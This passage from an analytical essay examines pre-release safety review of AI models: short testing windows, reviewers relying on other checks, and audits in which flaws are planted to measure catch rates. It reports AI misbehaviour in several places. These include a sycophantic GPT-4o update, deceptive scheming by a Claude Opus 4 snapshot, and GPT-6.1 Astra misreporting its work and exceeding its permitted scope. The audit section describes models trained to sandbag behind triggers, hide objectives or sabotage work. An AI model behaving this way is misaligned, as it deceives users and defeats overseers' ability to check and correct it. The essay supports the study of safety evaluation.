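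Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR first got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 working days before release, but it shared preliminary results after about 16. All the other testing periods stated in the table for 2025 and 2026 are shorter than 20 working days.

Testers can have much less time with the released version than the full testing window. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results for that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the finished report on 19 November. Except for results that clearly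 concern the early checkpoint, everything in the finished report dates from after the bug warning, so the main results come from at most a week of testing.

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI made more time for some kinds of checking. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October, though METR had already run one in February and March. None of these is a testing period before a particular release, so they don't show that testers now get more time before a launch.

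### Two accounts of hurried testing at OpenAI

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply its new rules for catastrophic risks. Three people told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May 2024 launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The testers completed them in one week despite complaints from employees, who still expected the model to pass.

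A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favourable account in the article that the Sun Journal reprinted. In April he had agreed a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team spent weeks rehearsing and booked human evaluators in several cities. He thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged the timing was "squeezed" and said the team had resolved not to do it again. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

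The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI respond to a bad result without missing its release date. But it could help only if a week of testing was long enough to reveal a problem. The preparations also included warning the Safety Advisory Group, a second layer of review, that the deadline would leave it limited time to analyse the findings. When reviewers work in sequence towards a fixed date, any delay at an early step leaves less time for the later ones.

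The Financial Times reported similar time pressure at OpenAI in April 2025. Eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently had only days to evaluate new models. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one of them, who knew about the testing of the then-unreleased o3: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Someone familiar with the work on GPT-4 said its testers had found some dangerous capabilities two months into testing.

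A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the model the public would get. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding tests for misuse only on older and less capable models. These tests include training a model further on specialised biological data to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI answered that no common standard requires such training, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automation had helped the company find a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

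METR had at least two weeks with o3 and o4-mini, so "just days" can't describe every tester's experience. But METR considered even two weeks short. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's explanation that it had tried the models only with simple supporting software and expected that more effort would get better performance out of them.

### How "nothing found" becomes "nothing there"

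Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and testers discover flaws of this kind at a constant rate that averages one discovery per 10 working days. The probability that they find it within *t* days is

1 − e^(−t/10)

The middle column of the table gives this probability for several windows. The last column shows what a reader should conclude from a clean report if they had previously put the chance of such a flaw at 50%.

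| Working days | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance that a model with a clean report has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 39% | 38% |
| 10 | 63% | 27% |
| 20 | 86% | 12% |
| 30 | 95% | 5% |

A clean report after 30 days of testing is good evidence that the flaw isn't there, but one after five days is weak evidence. Both might reach the next reviewer as "we found no serious problems". An accurate summary of the shorter test would be "we found nothing in the time available", but a reviewer can easily drop that qualification when condensing another's report. AI agents summarising parliamentary evidence often dropped this sort of limitation.

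Now suppose a second team, which also has five days, reads the first team's five-day report. The chance of a flaw has fallen from 50% to 38%, so the second team is still about three quarters as likely to find a flaw as the first team was. If the second team understands this and uses all five days, the two teams together will find an existing flaw 63% of the time. If it takes the report to mean there is no flaw and tests for only one day, they will find an existing flaw 45% of the time.

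The misreading gets worse with more reports. After three clean five-day reports, the chance of a flaw is still 18% if the teams searched independently, and 38% if they all ran the same tests, because the second and third reports then add no information. An executive with all three reports may nevertheless feel nearly certain that the model is safe.

Assuming a constant rate of discovery overstates how much testers find in short windows, because they need time to set up. If setup takes three days, a five-day window leaves two days of searching and an 18% chance of finding the flaw, while a 30-day window still gives a 93% chance. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release, and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. That refusal was probably more useful to the next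 reviewer than a report of no problems after a few days of testing, since it is hard to mistake for reassurance.

The 10-day average is invented, and real flaws vary a lot. If a flaw takes two months to find on average, as one discovery about GPT-4 might suggest, a five-day test has about an 11% chance of finding it. Other flaws turn up almost at once. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed only six hours of expert red-teaming to find a universal jailbreak (a general method for getting around a model's safeguards) in GPT-5.5. A short test is therefore worth running and its findings can be conclusive, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no flaws.

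Testers also need time to retest after a fix. OpenAI said publicly that it had dealt with AISI's jailbreak and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. AISI's six hours of testing therefore gave the launch approver some evidence about an earlier set of safeguards but much less about the released ones.

Even a long test can fail to reveal a model's problems. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such problems. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer of them, because that model could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI expanded on that caution on 9 September 2026, six days after it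 published the card and announced the release.

### Faster tests and staged releases

OpenAI's reply about automation is somewhat persuasive, because a day of testing can now cover much more than it did in 2023. In the worked example, testers who searched six times as fast would have a 95% chance of finding the flaw within five days.

Such gains come from reducing how much people have to review, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An AI monitor read 385 of the model's attempts at tasks and flagged 27 (7%) as possible cheating, of which people confirmed 14. The same monitor had caught 95% of a set of known cases, so METR's staff could concentrate on the flagged attempts and still expect to catch most cheating of a familiar kind.

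But automation speeds up only the tests that someone has already designed, and running them six times as fast won't reveal a flaw they can't detect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

Giving testers more days with the same tests wouldn't help. METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure. It also thought that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring, and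 an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide that access.

The failures OpenAI found through internal use better support its other answer, releasing models in stages. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from those failures, and then restored limited access. *GPT-5.6*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it would continue to test that model's safeguards during a preview period. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added evaluations that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. Each stage gives testers more time without holding up all use of the model.

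Staged release works best for harms that a company can notice and reverse, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering update to ChatGPT in April 2025. It works much less well if a model helps someone build a weapon during the preview, because that person still has the instructions after the company withdraws the model.

A staged release could also encourage social shirking, because early testers can expect someone to look again later. OpenAI could reduce this risk by writing down which problems it is leaving to each stage, so that testers before the preview know which ones only they will check.

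### Telling a short window from shirking

A short testing window is enough to explain the accounts of rushed testing, so they don't establish social shirking. The complaints about testing time for GPT-4o and o3 are, if anything, mild evidence against shirking, because someone who is counting on later reviewers has little reason to ask for more time. But the people who speak to journalists may well be the most conscientious, and their colleagues could be content with a short window.

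Managers could also shirk when they decide how long testers get. Suppose that an executive gives a red team five days because outside organisations will test the model as well. The red team experiences this as time pressure, but the cause is the executive's reliance on another check. The Washington Post's account attributes the short testing period for GPT-4o to a launch date, and doesn't report whether OpenAI's leaders were reassured by the outside red-teamers who had been testing since March. An investigator would have to ask the leaders what they thought would catch anything the preparedness team missed.

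Records of unused testing time would be more informative than complaints about deadlines. If a tester with ten days stops after six and leaves planned tests undone, something other than the deadline stopped them. They might have had another model to test, so an investigator would also need to know how they spent the other four days. If testers were still running new tests in the final hour, the deadline probably did limit their testing.

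It would also help if testers recorded, for each test they left out, whether they had run out of time or expected another team to do it. METR did something similar for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It named risks it had not assessed, listed the assurances from OpenAI that its conclusions depended on, and said it had not verified them. METR was relying on the developer rather than a later reviewer, but the same format would work for both.

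An unexpected delay would make it easier to tell whether testers skip tests because they lack time or because they leave them to the next team. When a company postpones a launch for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of computing power, its testers gain days they hadn't planned for. The extra days should lead them to run the skipped tests only if they had skipped them for lack of time.

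## Releases in which a reviewer raised or missed a problem

For a few releases, enough is public to trace what people at each review layer knew about a model and what they did about it. Most of the detail comes from the companies themselves or from people who had fallen out with them. The cases still help show whether anyone relied on another check or whether a simpler explanation, such as a missing test, fits better.

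### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gives the fullest account, which concerns a GPT-4o update that it finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a user report that ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking their medication.

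OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For such updates, its researchers often test many small training changes separately, then evaluate a single model that combines them. The changes in the April update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that, in combination, they may have made the model sycophantic.

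In one of the changes, OpenAI added a reward signal to help score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The signal was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

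OpenAI describes four kinds of check that a model like this goes through before launch.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI doesn't say |
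| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions. The expert testers are experienced model designers who talk to each new model to judge whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". In an A/B test, the company gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at how they react.

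OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI had some evaluations of deception and hallucination (making up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

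OpenAI may not have red-teamed this update. It reserves red-teaming for frontier models and for products that bring new risks, and it expected the update to be fairly subtle. In its account, OpenAI mentions no review of the update by a red team or by the Safety Advisory Group.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, but some felt that something was off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on that feeling alone. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

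OpenAI staff monitored how people used the update for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that it was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said that its testers had been noticing a problem that the other checks missed.

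### Why the user trial couldn't answer the testers

OpenAI gave the most weight to the check that was least able to reveal the model's flattery. The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning them. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore do well in the test because of that flaw. Since the training and the test shared this signal, a second test with the same measures would have missed the problem too.

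The favourable trial was good evidence that users would enjoy the update, but it gave the approver no reason to discount what the testers had felt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in five is seriously sycophantic, and that users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 70% of the others. A favourable trial then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 20% to 24%. If testers describe 60% of the sycophantic updates and 30% of the others as slightly off, their remark raises the chance further, to 39%.

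The testers may also have relied on the trial. They probably knew that one would follow, because OpenAI normally runs A/B tests only after its own staff think a model is promising. A tester who felt vaguely uneasy could have left it to the trial to show whether there was a problem. But OpenAI does not report how long the testers spent or what they tried, and the fact that they noticed something was off suggests they were paying attention. Reliance on another check is visible only in the launch decision, when OpenAI put good results from users ahead of a warning from staff.

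The missing test is a better candidate for diffusion of responsibility. Several groups at OpenAI knew enough about sycophancy to ask for a test, and each could have assumed that another group would. Alternatively, everyone may have known whose job it was but put more urgent work first. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had proposed a sycophancy test before April and who had the authority to add one.

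Georgetown Law puts more emphasis on pressure at the company. It lists the departure of many safety researchers over the previous year and the cuts to testing time that the Financial Times reported two weeks before the update. These may have made a poor decision more likely. But OpenAI's account does not connect them to this update, and more days of testing would not have helped much if nobody tested for sycophancy.

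After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also asked who was accountable for authorising the release, which OpenAI did not state in its account.

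### Approvals that nobody had given

A reviewer can also be misled about whether an earlier review took place. Two such episodes involve the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly. Microsoft says the board's processes date from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products, and they reviewed GPT-4 this way.

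*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's account of Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive, which is based on insiders' recollections. According to the summary, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

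The joint board apparently didn't get to review the model before the Indian test, so this isn't a case of careless reviewing. Microsoft's staff may not have thought a limited trial counted as a release, or they may have thought it could safely go ahead because the joint board would examine GPT-4 before the main launch. The second would be social shirking, since they would have skipped one check because they expected a later one. Hagey's account, as summarised, doesn't show which explanation is right.

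In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot's behaviour months earlier. A Microsoft executive had tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind, but according to Semafor he later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some. So even if reviewers had looked at feedback from India, they could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

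Microsoft told Semafor that its Indian tests of a chat feature had begun in late 2020 with earlier models. Some users may therefore have been complaining about a different system, so the complaints don't establish what GPT-4 did in India. They do show that a long trial offers little protection if nobody reads the complaints properly. The team's analysis contained no complaints, and this was taken as evidence that users had made none.

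The disputed approvals are more relevant to how reviewers rely on each other. A director who hears that a specialist board has cleared a feature has good reason to spend less time on it. Altman might have misled the directors or misunderstood what the joint board had decided, but in either case a director who believed him would have reviewed the features less closely.

In the worked model of free-riding, a lone reviewer misses a flaw 10% of the time, and one who counts on a second reviewer misses it 22% of the time. If there is no second reviewer, wrongly believing in one is therefore worse than knowing there is none. A director can easily guard against this by asking to see the joint board's recorded decision before relying on it.

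### Many sign-offs on one document at Meta

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards had permitted its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages were mistakes that conflicted with its policies and that it had removed them.

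Unlike with the GPT-4o update, finding this problem took no special test, because anyone who read the passages could see what they allowed. So either some of the approvers did not read them, or they read them and did not object, or they objected unsuccessfully.

Social shirking could explain the first possibility. A lawyer might skim a section on children, expecting the chief ethicist to read it closely, while the chief ethicist expected the policy staff to do so. Or each group might have read only the parts that concerned its own work, without knowing that nobody was reading the whole. The number of approvals isn't enough to establish what happened. Neither is Meta's description of the passages as mistakes, because a company would have reason to call them mistakes even if its staff had approved them deliberately.

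The document's editing history could reveal more, such as which approvers opened which sections, whether anyone commented on the passages about children, and whether each person approved the whole document or only part of it. If several people approved the whole document within minutes of receiving it, they very likely read it carelessly. An investigator would still need to ask them why, since each might have been just as careless as the only signer.

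### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In other cases, a reviewer raised a problem early enough to change what the company did. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released the model in May 2025. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived so readily that it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, either internally or externally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said that it had seen much of the same behaviour in its own tests and had since largely fixed the underlying problem.

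Apollo's warning was harder to set aside than the remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off, because it described specific behaviour and recommended a specific decision. Apollo had also tested an early snapshot, which left Anthropic time to keep training the model, though testers often complain about receiving early versions. Apollo's tests of that snapshot couldn't confirm that the fix had worked.

Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour itself, so the case is weak evidence that the outside review was necessary. It does show that two layers of review can find the same problem without either leaving it to the other. Apollo's advice may also have made it harder for Anthropic to underweight its own findings, but only people involved in the decision could say whether it did.

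### How OpenAI handled an uncertain result for Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said after internal evaluations that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, in response, the company would expand its safety testing and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

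OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required adequate safeguards during the development of any model that reached the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. Evaluators who suspected that Astra had reached the threshold therefore didn't have to persuade anyone that the suspicion mattered. The testers of the GPT-4o update had no such rule, so somebody had to weigh their unease against good scores.

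The evaluations were only one cause of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the preliminary evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in some frontier training to the break-in. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher security standards for them. It restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August. Without the break-in, the same test results might have led to a milder response.

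### GPT-6.1 Astra

The following month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks without human help. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

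Researchers raised concerns about OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes two main problems. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model scored worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations.

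GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", meaning that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. A model that ignores limits may also finish more tasks, so a measure of completed work could make this flaw look like progress, just as the A/B test had made GPT-4o's flattery look like quality. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

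This time OpenAI had separate tests for staying within scope and for honest reporting, and it treated poor results on them as a reason not to launch, as it had promised after the GPT-4o rollback. The promise may not have caused the decision, since OpenAI had many other reasons for caution by then. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, another of its models had accessed Australia's health system database, and days earlier the company had said it would pause training of its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

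Cancelling the launch may also have done OpenAI relatively little harm, because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra. But the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it has previously unveiled products, which makes it less likely that OpenAI shelved the model without a substantial reason.

It isn't clear how far the chain of review worked as designed. The public accounts credit "researchers" and "internal testing", but don't say whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against launch, whether leadership would have accepted a recommendation to go ahead, or whether employees had been using the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had required a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use. Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore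 have met the standard for internal use but not the one for release. If so, colleagues at the earlier stage should not have taken its approval for internal use as evidence that it was fit for release.

### Where someone relied on another check

| Case | Who knew of a problem beforehand | What happened | Reliance on another check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | Some expert testers, vaguely | Launched, then withdrawn | The launch decision relied on a user trial |
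| GPT-4 test in India | Not known | Went ahead without approval | Not known |
| GPT-4 enhancements | Toner, later | Directors heard of three approvals instead of one | Possibly by the directors |
| Meta's chatbot standards | Not known | Approved, later corrected | Not known |
| Claude Opus 4 snapshot | Apollo and Anthropic | Further training before release | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal evaluators, without certainty | More testing, some work paused | None reported |
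| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal researchers | Launch cancelled | None reported |

None of these cases establishes that a tester searched less because someone else would search too. The people who approved the GPT-4o update most clearly relied on another check, and OpenAI's directors are the next most likely to have done so. Both groups were near the top of the approval chain, where people work mostly from other people's conclusions.

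Part of this pattern probably comes from how the cases became public. A post-mortem usually explains a decision, and journalists look for the person who made it. Nobody publishes an account of a tester who stopped early because another team would test next.

The cases suggest that a warning is more likely to change a release if it comes with a rule, a measurement or a plain recommendation. The evaluators of GPT-6 Astra had a written threshold, those of GPT-6.1 Astra had scores lower than the previous model's, and Apollo advised against deployment, while the testers of the GPT-4o update had only a feeling. But the GPT-4o problem may have been the hardest to recognise, and the two Astra decisions came after incidents that had made OpenAI more cautious, so the form of the warning can't explain the whole difference.

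### What a case report leaves out

Failures become public more often than ordinary successes. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, so OpenAI couldn't have hidden the sycophantic update. If a tester had recognised the problem in March and a colleague had fixed it the same day, there would have been no post-mortem. Anonymous complaints are skewed in a similar way. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes a person who told the Washington Post, about GPT-4o's original launch, "We basically failed at the process". A satisfied colleague would not have had the same reason to speak up.

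The successes that become public are mainly dramatic ones, such as cancelled launches, which make a company look responsible. Publishing a list of the small flaws that reviewers caught would make its model look bad. The table also omits failures that nobody has noticed. Its success rate of about half is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often review works.

Hindsight also makes vague warnings look clearer than they were. If the invented rates from the GPT-4o example applied to 100 updates, 20 of them sycophantic, the testers would call 12 of the sycophantic updates slightly off, along with 24 of the 80 harmless ones. Two thirds of their warnings would be false alarms, and the share would be higher if sycophantic updates were rarer. A post-mortem would include only the warnings that turned out to be right. To judge whether OpenAI was careless in April 2025, we would need to know how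 often its testers had said the same about updates that caused no trouble.

If OpenAI blocked every update that felt slightly off to testers, it would hold back two harmless ones for each sycophantic one it stopped. Giving the testers another day to work out what bothers them would cause much less delay. They could try conversations in which a flattering answer would do harm, such as one with a user who wants to stop taking medication, and compare the new model's replies with the old one's. OpenAI did not say in its account whether anyone tried this before the launch.

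The main weakness of case reports is that they rarely record how much effort reviewers made. OpenAI was unusually open in its post-mortem about what its checks covered and how it reached its decision, but it did not report how many hours testers spent, how many conversations they had, or why they stopped. Those details would be hard to reconstruct later, because people who know that a launch went badly will remember their doubts better than the shortcuts they took. Reviewers could avoid this problem by recording which tests they skipped, and why, before the launch decision.

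Outsiders could then compare those records with what happened, if the company let them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI shows that this may be difficult, because Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. A reviewer's admission that they had relied on the next team would often be impossible to prove independently, so it could go unpublished if OpenAI refused to attest to it.

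## Planting known flaws to measure what reviewers catch

Case reports can't show what share of a model's flaws the reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many flaws there were. A company can estimate that share by planting flaws itself. Someone outside the review trains or edits a model to give it a flaw of a known kind and severity, keeps the details secret, and hands the model to the reviewers as if it were an ordinary candidate for release. That person then calculates the catch rate by counting how many of the planted flaws the reviewers reported.

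Software engineers used the method in the 1970s, adding bugs to programs for testers to find. Gerald Weinberg, who described it in 1970, saw it mainly as a way to train, motivate and evaluate programmers. He borrowed it from SAGE, an American air-defence system that used it to keep radar operators alert. Using it to motivate people conflicts a little with using it to measure what they catch, since people who know they may be tested probably work harder than usual, which makes the measured catch rate too high.

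### Tests on AI models

The best-known test on a language model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and not to admit this. Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of them found the hidden objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed.

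Only one team lost, so the difference in access could be a coincidence, as that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. People can't repeat the test once they know the answer, so Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that tools for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were key to winning. This supports the access explanation, although Anthropic had also used this test while developing the agents.

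A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. So if Anthropic pooled more than four, either the agents tended to fail together or the pooling process didn't always recognise the right answer. Another Anthropic agent, which looks for any worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

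AuditBench is a much larger set of tests. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions for each behaviour, using every combination of two methods of instilling it and two methods of training the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

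The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered just as much. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

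Some agents also received the results of an earlier automated audit. Those that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that had only chat, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the earlier audit. Agents with access to these results caught a model that gives in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But they caught a model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 runs, down from 60, and their overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. This shows that a later reviewer who starts from an earlier one's report can miss flaws they would otherwise catch. The cause isn't necessarily social shirking, because the summaries contained evidence about the model and may have distracted the agents.

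Human auditors did badly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a test by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations. A team examined five models, two of which hid their abilities unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, though two had distracting habits, such as switching languages. After up to 160 person-hours, the team had classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two hiding their abilities.

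The researchers then let the team train the models and gave it another 80 person-hours. Training Cedar on one correct answer made its scores jump, which revealed its planted flaw. But the team lost confidence in its one earlier success and ended with two of five correct. It ran out of time for tests that, judging by later analysis, would probably have caught the other model. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

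Anthropic has tested a lighter version of the audit it runs before its own releases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. Bowman, who does a similar job in the company's real audits, used an automated agent's results to classify all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. But catching three out of three is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 44%, and these saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.

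Another high catch rate comes from a narrower task. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Eight were clean, and the other 24 each had one planted flaw, such as a risk factor whose effect ran backwards. GPT-6 Astra could see only the models' predictions. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, or 96%. All three misses involved the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. However, the flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for.

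| Test | Who searched | Planted flaws caught | Clean models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks and colleagues | Human teams | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | None |
| Anthropic, hidden objective | One agent | 13% of attempts | None |
| Anthropic, hidden objective | Many agents, pooled | 42% of attempts | None |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One agent | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with best tool | None |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 suspected |
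| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same team, able to train models | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 suspected |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Person with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 suspected |
| Liu and Yang | GPT-6 Astra | 23 of 24 | Problems listed in 21 of 24 audits |

An auditor can catch more flaws by reporting everything that looks odd, so a fair test also needs clean models and a count of false alarms. Of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their check. Most of those were real but too small to pass, and 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The long lists were still usable because GPT-6 Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it.

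### Estimating how many flaws remain

Suppose a company plants 20 flaws in a model and its reviewers catch 14, a catch rate of 70%. They also find 21 natural flaws that nobody planted. If they were equally good at finding natural flaws, those 21 are 70% of the total:

21 / 0.70 = 30

So there were about 30 natural flaws, and nine remain. (A company can also estimate the number of hidden flaws from the overlap between two separate teams' findings.)

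The estimate is much less precise than it looks because only 20 flaws were planted. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so the total number of natural flaws could be anywhere from 25 to 44, with 4 to 23 still unfound. Even this range doesn't account for chance in which natural flaws the reviewers found.

The interval also assumes that each planted flaw is a separate test. Liu and Yang's three audits of a model always agreed on whether they found its flaw, so the second and third audits added no information about the catch rate. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula for the effective number of observations:

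n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

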